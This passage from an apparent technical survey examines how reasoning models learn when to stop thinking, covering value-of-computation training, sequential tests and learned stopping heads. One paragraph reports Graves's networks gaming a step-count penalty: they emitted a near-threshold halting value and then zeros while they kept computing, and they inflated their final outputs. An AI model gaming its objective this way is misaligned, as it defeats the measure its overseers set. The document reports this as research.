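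De Sabbata and colleagues run five rounds of writing traces, keeping the above-average ones and training on them. In each round, they retrain the original model on traces from the latest version. The first round's prompts include worked examples because the model has not yet learned the format. They use 1,024 questions from each of ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), GSM8K and ProofWriter (logical deduction).

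De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR and with giving the untrained model worked examples in its prompt. STaR is a similar training method that keeps any trace leading to the correct answer, whatever its length. The table gives averages over the four test sets, with accuracy rescaled.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
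| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | VOC-based reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VOC-based reward | 63.5% | 146 |

Training with the VOC-based reward cut token use by 35% to 42% compared with prompting and by 23% to 32% compared with STaR. Its accuracy was slightly higher than STaR's, but the difference is within the margin of error. On a broad multiple-choice test that neither method had trained on, it used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than STaR, and accuracy was slightly higher for the smaller model and slightly lower for the larger one.

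The finished model does not need to calculate this score, and it could not do so on a new question because it does not have the correct answer. The score also applies to a complete trace, so it cannot help the model decide whether to write the next step. The model could still learn to predict the score, but training does not require this, because the model never receives the score. A trace that beats its question's average by 0.01 enters the training set in the same way as one that beats it by 3.

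If a model learned to adjust its reasoning to each question, its traces should shorten most where reasoning helps least. The smaller model's traces fit this pattern. They were 44% shorter than STaR's on questions that the untrained model could answer directly and 26% shorter on the rest. The larger model's traces were 31% shorter in both groups, and a general tendency to write less would explain that reduction just as well as adjustment to each question. STaR-trained models also wrote less on the easier questions, although nothing in their training penalized length.

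### Why the sign is enough

Let Δ be the expected net reward of continuing minus that of stopping. A network needs only the sign of Δ to choose between the two.

Suppose Δ is +0.03, −0.01 and +0.40 in three states. The best policy is to continue in the first and third states and stop in the second. Values of +0.50, −0.20 and +0.001 would lead to the same choices, although they rank the first and third states in the opposite order. Multiplying each state's Δ by any positive number, even a different one for each state, leaves the policy unchanged. Infinitely many sets of values therefore give the same policy, and a network that has learned the policy need not contain any of them.

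The policy can also be much simpler than the values. A half-finished proof may be worth completing whether the remaining steps would add 0.05 or 0.50 to the expected reward. To choose correctly, a network only has to recognize that the proof is unfinished and that it can be completed. Estimating the gain would require predicting how likely the proof is to succeed and what answer the network would give without it.

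This argument is strongest when the penalty per token is fixed. In the 200-token example, continuing raises the expected reward by 0.05 before the penalty, so the best choice changes at a penalty of 0.00025 per token. A network that chose correctly at every penalty would have to switch at exactly that point, and an observer could calculate the 0.05 gain from it. Correct choices at a few effort levels would only place the gain within a range.

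The argument also does not rule out value estimates. A network has to handle far more states than it could memorize, so training favours compact rules. One such rule, which covers every state, is to estimate the gain from further computation and subtract a penalty for using it. The network might well learn this rule where no simpler one works.

### Values that an observer can read off the output

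Some training methods make the size of Δ matter too. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, to keep a network from settling on one option too early. Let *p* be the probability of continuing, and let Q_c and Q_s be the expected net rewards of continuing and stopping. With an entropy bonus of strength T, called the temperature, the best *p* is the one that maximizes

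*p* Q_c + (1 − *p*) Q_s + T × [−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (Q_c − Q_s) / T = Δ / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of continuing. If Δ = 0.03 and T = 0.1, the log-odds are 0.3 and the network should continue with probability 0.57. If Δ = 0.40, the probability is 0.98, and if Δ = −0.01, it is 0.48. Values of Δ with the same sign now lead to different policies, and an observer who knows T can calculate Δ from the network's output. With many steps, Q_c also includes expected later entropy bonuses, so Δ is not exactly the value of computation defined earlier.

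A penalty for departing from a reference model has a similar effect. Developers often use one to keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour during reinforcement learning. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence and the reference model continues with probability *p*₀, the best policy satisfies

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) = Δ / β

Here the value is encoded in the policy's change from the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model continues 90% of the time, a log-odds of 2.20. A Δ of 0.03 raises the log-odds to 2.50 and the probability to 0.92. An observer who ignored the reference would calculate Δ as 0.25, more than eight times its actual value. If Δ were −0.01, the trained model would still continue 89% of the time, even though stopping would earn more.

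PonderNet has a penalty of this kind, and its reference is a fixed distribution of halting times. Suppose β = 0.1 and the expected error is 0.03 lower at step 3 than at step 2. An ideally trained network's odds of halting at step 3 rather than step 2 would then be *e*^0.3, or about 1.35, times the reference odds.

Without an entropy bonus or a reference penalty, the best policy depends only on the sign of Δ. The best probability of continuing is 1 whether Δ is 0.001 or 0.40. A real network's log-odds of continuing stay finite because training ends before the probability reaches 1. They may still be somewhat higher where Δ is larger, since a larger Δ raises them faster, but they also depend on how often similar states came up in training.

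Graves's work gives a reason not to read too much into such outputs. In one variant, he treated each halting output as a probability and penalized the expected number of steps. The networks learned to output a number just below the halting threshold at the first step, then zeros until the step at which they stopped. This kept the expected number of steps low while they continued to compute. They also made their final results much larger in magnitude, so that these still dominated the weighted average. An observer might have taken the high first output to mean that stopping immediately was nearly the best choice, when it only served to reduce the penalty.

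Even if training reaches the regularized optimum and the log-odds match Δ/T exactly, it is debatable whether the network uses Δ. One can reasonably argue that it does, because the log-odds rise and fall with the value of continuing and determine how likely the network is to continue. They count as an estimate of that value if an estimate is an internal quantity that tracks something and guides behaviour accordingly.

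This definition is too broad, because a lookup table could meet it. Suppose Heckerman and colleagues' approach produced a table that stored probabilities of continuing instead of actions, with 0.574 for one state and 0.475 for another. An observer who knew that T was 0.1 could recover values of about 0.03 and −0.01. But the program would only look up a row and continue with the stored probability. All the estimating would have happened before it ran, which is amortized metareasoning. The log-odds formula describes the best policy under a given training objective, so it holds for any network that has learned that policy, however the network works inside.

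Unlike a table, a network can produce good log-odds for states it has never seen. This does not show that it compared estimates of what the options are worth, because a policy can also generalize if the new states share the features that mattered in training. If the network did compare such estimates, tripling the price in the 200-token example would lower the probability of continuing from 0.57 to 0.48 once the network registered the change. A table built for the old price would still give 0.57.

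## The view that difficulty cues and confidence thresholds are enough

A trained policy can draw on anything the network detects in the question and the trace. On the simplest view, one number may be enough, such as how hard the problem looks, how confident the model is in its draft answer, or how long that answer has stayed the same.

### Rules that use one signal

Many of these rules interrupt the trace to get a trial answer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced DEER, which makes the model answer when it writes "Wait", a word that often marks a switch in its reasoning. DEER then measures the model's confidence in that answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives this confidence as the average of the highest probability at each token of the answer. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, the confidence is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, DEER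 ends the trace there. If the confidence is below the threshold, DEER discards the trial answer and lets the model continue.

An entropy rule measures how spread out the model's probability is over possible answers. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. The rule ends computation once the average entropy falls below a set level. An agreement rule ends computation once the answer no longer changes, regardless of the probabilities. Dynasor, which Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) tested in *TERMINATOR*, requests an answer at fixed intervals and stops once eight in a row agree. Other rules measure agreement between separate attempts at the same question. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one that keeps sampling answers until the leading one is very probably the answer the model gives most often.

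A rule can also set the length of the reasoning in advance. It estimates the question's difficulty and looks up a budget, such as the best one Zhou and colleagues measured at that level. *The Zero-Step Thinking* treats this choice as a harder form of early exit because there is no reasoning to evaluate yet.

A confidence rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. On MATH-500, stopping on confidence alone gave lower accuracy than stopping when the model wrote the end-of-trace marker right after its trial answer. Models learn when to write that marker during training, so in this comparison a learned stopping decision worked better than calculated confidence.

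### The condition a cue must meet

Let z be the value of the cue. A rule that uses only z can match the best policy if and only if all states with the same z share a best choice, meaning that Δ, the net gain from continuing instead of stopping, is never positive in one and negative in another. For a single threshold to match the best policy, all values of z at which the rule should stop must also lie on one side of all values at which it should continue.

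The rule loses nothing by treating states alike when stopping is right in all of them, whatever the size of Δ in each. A cue that fails the condition can still be nearly good enough. If Δ is +0.02 in 5% of the states at some confidence level and negative in the rest, always stopping there loses an average of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The loss can be much larger when equally confident states differ in how much further reasoning would help.

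### Wald's test

Confidence meets the condition exactly in one classic problem. An agent must decide whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, with each equally likely beforehand. After each toss, the agent can answer or toss again. A right answer adds 1 to its score, and each toss subtracts 0.01.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of four heads gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.835. The next toss has the same chances and the same cost whether the agent reached that lead after 4 tosses or 104, so the best choice is the same.

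The best policy is therefore to stop at a fixed lead. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* *Test*, give formulas for the accuracy and average number of tosses at each lead, which produce these figures:

| Lead at which the agent stops | Probability of being right | Average tosses | Net reward at 0.01 per toss | Net reward at 0.02 per toss |
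|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 3.8 | 0.654 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 8.1 | 0.690 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 13.4 | 0.701 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 19.2 | 0.692 | 0.500 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per toss, the agent should stop when heads or tails leads by 4. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that for any penalty per toss, stopping at some fixed lead does at least as well as any other policy. They mark where an arbitrary policy stops on a grid of heads and tails, then turn it into a fixed-lead policy through a series of small changes. Only one of these changes can make the policy worse, and they can make its effect as small as they like.

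While the test runs, the agent only has to count the lead, not calculate the value of continuing. The designer needs that value to choose the threshold. With a lead of 3, continuing is worth about 0.011 more than stopping, and with a lead of 4 it is worth about 0.005 less. The counting agent does better than a myopic agent, which compares values under the single-step assumption. After the first toss, one more can only extend the lead to 2 or produce a tie, and neither gives the agent a better answer to switch to. The myopic agent correctly calculates that the next toss alone gains nothing, so it stops and earns 0.590 instead of 0.701.

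The best threshold depends on the penalty for each toss. When that penalty is 0.02, the best lead to stop at falls to 2, and an agent that still waited for a lead of 4 would earn 0.567 instead of 0.615.

Abraham Wald published the general version, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it optimal in 1948. The test divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower threshold. *ConSol* (2025) applies the test to repeated answers from a language model and sets the thresholds from acceptable error rates. For example, rates of 5% and 10% give thresholds of 18 and about 0.105. *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) describes the Bayesian version, in which the agent stops when its posterior probability leaves a fixed interval.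 The best interval does not depend on the prior.

These results require two hypotheses, independent pieces of evidence, a constant penalty per observation and no deadline. Reasoning traces fit these conditions poorly because there are usually more than two possible answers, each step builds on the ones before, and tokens are often capped. Separate samples are closer to independent, but they show which answer the model gives most often, not whether it is right. Even in statistics, explicit solutions are rare once a hypothesis covers a range of possible values, according to *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021).

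### Deadlines and unknown difficulty

Suppose the agent has a lead of 3 and three tosses left. Even three tails in a row would only produce a tie, so the remaining tosses can't improve its answer and it should stop. Without the deadline, it should continue. Its confidence is 0.771 in both cases, so the best threshold must fall as the deadline approaches.

Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, review earlier calculations of how the best decision threshold falls over time. When Rapoport and Burkheimer fixed the maximum number of observations in advance, the best threshold collapsed as the observations ran out. Frazier and Yu made the deadline random, and the best threshold fell more steeply when the deadline was sooner on average or harder to predict.

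Unknown difficulty has a similar effect because slow progress is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the coins are fair, so tossing them reveals nothing and the agent can only guess. After two heads in two tosses, the coin has a 0.51 chance of being informative, and the agent's answer has about a 0.60 chance of being right. After 58 heads and 50 tails, the answer is about as likely to be right as before, but the chance that the coin is informative has fallen to 0.22.

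If each toss carries a penalty of 0.005, the agent should continue in the early state, because tossing until the lead reaches 4 in either direction would gain about 0.019 after penalties. In the later state it should stop, because more tosses are useless if the coin is fair, and a lead of 8 already gives the right answer 96% of the time if the coin is informative.

Malhotra and colleagues calculated the best evidence thresholds for mixtures of two difficulty levels. In their model, observations take time but carry no other penalty, and the agent maximizes its reward per unit of time. The best threshold eventually fell to zero when some problems were completely uninformative, but it stayed constant or rose for mixtures of easy and medium problems. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* notes that a constant threshold is also best for this goal when every problem is equally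 hard.

Someone who favours simple rules can accept all of this and make the rule depend on the number of tosses as well. The best choice depends only on the lead and the number of tosses left in the deadline example, and only on the lead and the number of tosses taken with the mixed coins. A designer can work out the best choice for every combination in advance, so the agent still only has to count. But this works because the designer knows the mixture of coins, and nobody has an equally exact description of the problems a reasoning model will face.

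### Training a model to recognize a settled answer

A finished trace shows when the answer stopped changing. In *SETTLE*, Brown, Fu and Chris Russell (2026) used this to train a model to stop. They had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, write 1,000 traces on 50 mathematics problems and prompted it for a short answer at up to 40 points in each. They labelled a point "stop" if the answer there and every later answer matched the final one, and "continue" otherwise. In one trace, the model answered 107° at 1,235 tokens, changed to 106°, and later returned to 107°. The stop labels begin at 1,573 tokens, after which the answer no longer changed.

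Training makes the marker that closes the trace more likely at stop points and less likely at continue points. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original. The finished model, called Settle, stops by writing the marker and needs no trial answers.

On MATH-500, Settle reduced the average response from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%, which is within the margin of error. When capped at 4,096 tokens, the original model used slightly more tokens than Settle, 3,115 on average, but its accuracy fell to 87.7%. Learning when to stop also worked better than imitating shorter traces. Brown and colleagues trained a model to imitate the same traces, cut at the first stable answer, and it scored 87.5% with about 2,350 tokens. A version of Settle trained to stop sooner scored 93.7% with almost the same number.

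Settle also learned more than how long traces usually last. Brown and colleagues compared points at the same token count and measured how often the closing marker was more probable where the answer was correct and would stay correct. This was the case about 81% of the time for Settle and 51% for the original model, against a chance level of 50%. Among points where the current answer was already correct, the figures were about 70% and 50%.

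A rule set by hand did nearly as well. With frequent checks, DEER scored 94.8% using 3,153 tokens, including its trial answers. In single runs, lowering its confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 left accuracy between 94.6% and 94.9%, so the exact threshold seems to matter little on these problems. For Qwen3 models, though, DEER has also required the model to write the closing marker after its trial answer, and that learned choice may have largely determined when the model stopped reasoning.

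Settle's savings carried over to other tests better than its accuracy did. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it used 36% fewer tokens and accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.4%. On Minerva, another quantitative benchmark, it used 49% fewer tokens but accuracy fell from 48.2% to 44.5%. Settle used the same setting throughout, so the fall on Minerva suggests that one setting does not suit every kind of problem.

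Nagle and colleagues trained TERMINATOR to detect when the model's final answer first appears. In the 107° example, that would be at 1,235 tokens, since the later change to 106° was only temporary. They used another reasoning model to find this point in each training trace. TERMINATOR is one extra network layer that reads the reasoning model's internal state at every token and outputs "yes" or "no". It ends the trace when most of its last ten predictions are "yes".

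Across tests of mathematics, coding and science, TERMINATOR shortened traces by an average of 14% to 55%. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average time per MATH-500 problem fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though the extra layer slowed the generation of each token. Versions trained on a single subject did less well on other subjects. One trained only on coding shortened traces on science questions by just 4%. The signs of a finished answer seem to differ between subjects, so a cue may need to be learned separately for each.

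### Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

A threshold on a noisy signal can trigger by accident, and each new check gives it another chance. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deal with this by accumulating evidence over several steps. They found that the entropy of a model's trial answers tends to stay high for a while and then drop sharply. They detect the drop with CUSUM, a standard method for finding changes in a sequence.

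CUSUM keeps a running score S that starts at zero:

S = max(0, previous S + Z)

Here Z is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest entropy is after the drop than before it. Suppose the values of Z are −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The score goes from 0 to 0.5, 2.5 and 5.0, so with a threshold of 4 the rule stops at the fourth step, although no single reading would have been enough. If the drop never comes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least *e*⁴, or about 55 steps. The standard theory assumes independent readings, and the readings in a trace are not independent, but Xu and colleagues argue that the method tolerates some dependence.

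Xu and colleagues tested three models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. CUSUM averaged 63.1% accuracy with 12,413 tokens, while complete traces averaged 64.3% with 13,814 tokens. DEER averaged 59.8% accuracy. They report that CUSUM used 11.1% fewer tokens than complete traces, although the averages across the three models give about 10%. In the traces they used to set up the method, the drop came 30% to 34% of the way through on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. A fixed rule can therefore give hard problems more computation without estimating difficulty.

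Lee, Han and Kim (2026) use a betting score called an e-process in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that the signal will exceed its own slow-moving average. If the gambler stakes half the current wealth and the signal exceeds the average by 0.5, the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Eleven such steps raise it above 10, and the rule then accepts the current answer. If the signal had no tendency to exceed its average, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 10 would be at most 1 in 10, however often the rule checked. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and if that gambler wins, the system abandons the trace and uses a fallback.

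Lee and colleagues tested 12 combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks. When the rule could only accept answers early, it reached 56.7% accuracy using at most half the usual tokens. The best alternative, which needed 50 sample problems to set its threshold, reached 54.5%. The e-process worked well when its signal was how long the answer had stayed the same, but it did poorly at low budgets when the signal was confidence or entropy, which levelled off too early.

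The guarantees limit false alarms about the signal but not wrong answers, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A model can settle firmly on a mistake, and both rules would then stop without violating their guarantees.

### Labels without a price

Settle's labels record only whether the answer changed, not utility or a penalty for computation. They don't depend on correctness, so a model that settles on a wrong answer also gets stop labels. Labels based on correct answers would have differed at only 689 of 40,000 points. A model can therefore learn when to stop without seeing a reward or computation penalty for each trace.

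The labels are still closely related to the value of computation. If the answer never changes again, the rest of the trace gained nothing, so stopping would have been right under any positive penalty on computation. The continue labels are harder to justify, because a later change may turn a right answer into a wrong one or improve the answer too little to be worth the extra tokens.

That weighing enters through a number *w*, which sets how heavily training penalizes continuing after the answer has settled, relative to stopping too soon. Suppose the answer has probability *q* of being settled, given the trace so far. Minimizing Settle's loss at a labelled point gives

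*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the probability of stopping. With *w* = 0.10, stopping becomes more likely than continuing once *q* passes 0.91. With *w* = 0.25, it does so at 0.80. An observer who knew *w* could calculate *q* from an ideally trained model's output, but not Δ. The output would be an estimate of whether the answer has settled, not of what continuing is worth.

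One can fairly reply that Brown and colleagues had already set a trade-off between tokens and accuracy. They chose stability as the target because they wanted to save tokens without losing accuracy, and they chose *w* = 0.10 over 0.25 because it gave better accuracy on 144 development problems. Raising *w* to 0.25 would have saved another 548 tokens per problem but reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Whoever picks between those settings decides how much a point of accuracy is worth, as a designer does when setting the lead in Wald's test.

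This reply shows that good budgeting needs a purpose somewhere, but not that the purpose has to be a quantity inside the network. The people who trained Settle weighed the costs and benefits, and the model only had to learn to recognize a settled answer. It might still estimate values internally, since Qwen3-4B was already a reasoning model before Brown and colleagues trained it, but nothing in Settle's training requires it to. If tokens became ten times as expensive, the model would keep stopping at the same points until someone chose a new *w* and trained it again.

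## When a confidence threshold falls short

A confidence threshold decides when to stop reasoning based on how likely the current answer is to be right. That decision should also depend on how further reasoning could change the answer. Two drafts may be equally likely to be wrong, but one may need only a final line of arithmetic while the other may be an attempt at a problem the model will never solve.

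### Stopping as a choice between two values

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, designed a stopping method around this difference. They score a trace that stops at a given point as

reward = A − λL

where A is 1 if the answer at that point is right and 0 if it is wrong, L is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the price of a token. Before anyone has graded the answer, A stands for the probability that it is right. The highest expected reward from state *s* onwards, V(*s*), then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

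V(*s*) = max{ A(*s*), E[V(*s′*) − λ × tokens in the next step] }

The first term is the value of answering now, and the second is the continuation value. Tokens already used don't affect the choice because their number is the same whether the model stops or continues. The best policy stops when A(*s*) is at least as large as the continuation value. In the earlier 200-token example, A is 0.60. The continuation value is 0.63 at the lower price, so the policy continues, and 0.59 at the higher price, so it stops. A confidence threshold replaces the continuation value with one fixed number for every state.

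Ehab and colleagues trained a small policy head that outputs only a probability of stopping, and neither value. They had a reasoning model write complete traces on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They then cut each trace after every paragraph, forced an answer at each cut and graded it. The head consists of one linear layer and retrained copies of the model's last two layers, and it reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph.

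Training raises the expected reward over each recorded trace. Suppose a trace has three paragraphs of 100 tokens, λ is 0.0001, and the forced answers are wrong, right and right. Stopping after each paragraph would earn −0.01, 0.98 and 0.97. If the head stops with probability 0.1 after the first paragraph and 0.6 after the second, and the trace ends after the third, the expected reward is about 0.877. Raising the second probability to 0.7 increases the expected reward to about 0.878, so training increases that probability.

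Ehab and colleagues write that the policy "must compare the value of stopping now with the value of continuing". Their Bellman equation compares these values, but the head only has to learn the resulting choices and need not make the comparison itself. A separate policy must also be trained for each compute penalty, so the method is a clear case of amortized metareasoning.

### Two states with the same confidence

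Ehab and colleagues prove that the best fixed threshold can do worse than the best policy by any factor, however large. Their proof uses two equally likely states. In both, the current answer has a 0.05 chance of being right. In the promising state, one more token produces a certainly correct answer. In the hopeless state, the model writes 89 more tokens and ends with a wrong answer. With λ = 0.01, the possible policies earn:

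| Policy | Promising state | Hopeless state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Continue in both | 0.99 | −0.89 | 0.05 |
| Continue only in the promising state | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

A threshold of 0.05 or lower stops in both states, and a higher one continues in both. No threshold can produce the policy in the third row, so none earns more than 0.05, while the best policy earns 0.52.

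The factor grows as the current answer gets worse. If the current answer has a 0.001 chance of being correct and the useless continuation takes 99 tokens, the best policy earns 0.4955 and the best threshold earns 0.001, a ratio of nearly 500. The absolute loss, however, stays below 0.5, or half the value of a correct answer, in every version of this example.

The threshold fails because the probability of being right is the same in two states with different best choices, which violates the condition a cue must meet. The rule needs a feature that distinguishes those states. More accurate confidence would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the rule uses the exact probability.

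Suppose the trace in the promising state ends with an unfinished sum and the trace in the hopeless state does not. A policy that continues whenever the last line is an unfinished sum earns the full 0.52 without calculating the 0.99 or the −0.89 or using λ. An agent that compares values but cannot detect the unfinished sum does no better than the threshold, because it would estimate the value of continuing as 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.05, the same as the value of stopping. The theorem therefore refutes rules that rely on confidence alone, but not amortized metareasoning.

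Real traces contain thousands of relevant features, and a network may still combine them most easily by estimating the continuation value, but a proof about two states cannot establish this. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) contains a similar proof with the same limit. If continuing is worthwhile in some states at a given step and not in others, the best rule has to depend on the state, but a learned policy can do that as well as a calculated value can.

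### How OS-Pruner performed

Ehab and colleagues compared OS-Pruner with methods that stop reasoning when a score passes a fixed threshold. One is a probe with the same architecture as their policy head, trained to predict whether the current answer is right. Another, FlashThink, uses a separate language model to check whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per trace. DRPO-7B is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to produce shorter traces.

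| Model and test | Full trace | Threshold probe | FlashThink | OS-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 76.9%, 2,247 | 76.5%, 2,027 | 78.1%, 1,325 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME | 48.0%, 9,873 | 47.9%, 9,846 | 45.3%, 8,602 | 47.1%, 9,190 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, average of three tests | 84.4%, 2,468 | 83.9%, 2,417 | 82.9%, 2,181 | 82.7%, 2,189 |
| DRPO-7B, AIME | 44.4%, 4,359 | 44.4%, 4,354 | 43.5%, 4,221 | 36.9%, 2,006 |

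The comparison with the probe is the most informative, because the two networks have the same structure and take the same internal states as input. On MATH-500, OS-Pruner used about 40% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. That gap probably overstates its advantage, because Ehab and colleagues tried no probe threshold below 0.70 and chose each method's best setting for each test using that test's results. But OS-Pruner also did better when each method kept one setting across all three tests. With the Qwen model, OS-Pruner at λ = 0.00001 averaged 71.6% accuracy with 3,670 tokens, while the probe at 0.70 averaged 67.9% with 3,751.

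On GPT-OSS-20B, FlashThink did about as well as OS-Pruner. It also compares a single score to a fixed threshold, but the score comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the whole trace so far. A threshold can evidently work well when the score reflects enough about the reasoning. The token counts exclude the second model's work, so OS-Pruner would still take less computation to run.

On AIME with DRPO-7B, OS-Pruner halved the tokens but lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, a poor result by most standards. This is partly because of how Ehab and colleagues chose the setting. They describe a score equal to the fraction of tokens saved minus seven times the relative loss in accuracy, which would give this setting about −0.64. Their table lists +0.17, which fits a much lighter penalty of five times the loss in percentage points. The most cautious setting, which reached 43.1% accuracy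 with 3,870 tokens, would have ranked highest under the formula as described.

OS-Pruner's savings also depend on forcing an immediate answer. When Ehab and colleagues let the Qwen model answer freely on AIME, the strictest setting cut its average trace from 9,874 tokens to 3,601. But the model kept reasoning in its answer, which grew from 366 tokens to 5,220, so the total fell by only 14%. Forcing the answer can lower accuracy, because the model often finishes its reasoning in the answer section. With full traces, it scored 77.4% on MATH-500 when forced to answer immediately and 91.8% when allowed to answer freely.

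### Problems that more thought will not solve

The hopeless state in the theorem has counterparts in practice. Suppose 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.96 on an easy problem, from 0.40 to 0.70 on a moderately hard one, and from 0.02 to 0.03 on one far beyond the model's ability. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for those tokens is 0.10, so continuing has a net value of +0.20 on the moderately hard problem and −0.09 on each of the other two.

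A rule that gives harder problems more tokens would use the most on the third problem. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would do the same, because the model never becomes confident and runs until it reaches its cap. With a cap of 16,000 tokens, the penalty for the tokens used would be 1.6, while even a correct answer is worth only 1.

The rule "harder means longer" works better when the model can solve nearly every problem. Qwen3-4B solves about 95% of MATH-500, so extra reasoning is useful even on most of the hard problems. On more difficult tests, a long trace can be a sign that the model is getting the problem wrong. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that, on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain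 this, since the comparison is between responses to the same problem. But it doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, because an attempt that goes wrong may take longer to finish.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a second threshold for giving up. The model stops with an answer if its confidence reaches the upper threshold, and abandons the problem if its confidence falls to the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses tokens:

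lower threshold = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*n* − *sB*)))

Here *n* is the number of tokens used and *B* is the full budget. The threshold climbs from about *l* to about *u*, *s* is the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway up, and *c* sets how steeply it climbs. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.0005 and a budget of 16,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.11 at 4,000 tokens, 0.45 at 8,000 and 0.79 at 12,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.30 would stop at about 6,600 tokens. With only an upper threshold of 0.9, the same trace would use all 16,000.

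Developers choose how often the model may accept a wrong answer and how often it may give up on a problem it would have solved. The method then finds suitable thresholds using a sample of problems with known answers, and adds a margin because the sample is small. In tests with 50 sample problems, both error rates stayed below the chosen limits with the margin but often exceeded them without it.

The benefit of adding a lower threshold depends on how many problems the model cannot solve. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME problems with graduate-level science questions and labelled each one by whether Qwen3-8B could solve it within the full budget. When solvable problems outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. When at least half were unsolvable, many traces used the full budget under the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower one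 saved tokens at similar accuracy. Most solvable problems stopped at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones at the lower.

The system uses only a confidence score, a token count and preset thresholds, without estimating the value of continuing on a particular problem. It can still fail when confidence rises late, and it could not solve the two-state example because both states have the same confidence after the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues also found that the lower threshold worked less reliably when they set it on short traces and tested it on long ones.

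### Audits of confidence and agreement

Agreement between successive trial answers is a weaker signal than confidence. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 rules that stop when recent trial answers agree, using two models and three sets of competition problems. No rule met any of the three standards they had set in advance. The strictest standard allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point and required the rule to save at least 10% of tokens, while the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. Only 40 rules kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens.

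Early agreement often reflects the request for an answer more than the state of the reasoning. Mo and colleagues asked for an answer in two different wordings at the same points in each trace, and in the first tenth of the trace the two answers differed 54% of the time. A model that has not finished reasoning will still give an answer when asked, and it may repeat that placeholder many times. One rule that saved 32% of tokens stopped 216 times on answers that the model later abandoned in the full trace. In 155 of those cases, continuing would have changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 16 it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Settle's training labels avoid this problem because they require agreement with every later answer.

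Confidence did much better in the same audit, where DEER met all three standards. At the setting Mo and colleagues report for the strictest standard, DEER saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. With a higher confidence threshold, it saved 20.8% without losing accuracy. Some of the saving came from DEER's choice of when to ask for a trial answer. When Mo and colleagues measured confidence at the fixed points they had used for agreement, the largest saving within a one-point loss was 13.9%, still far above the 0.2% for agreement.

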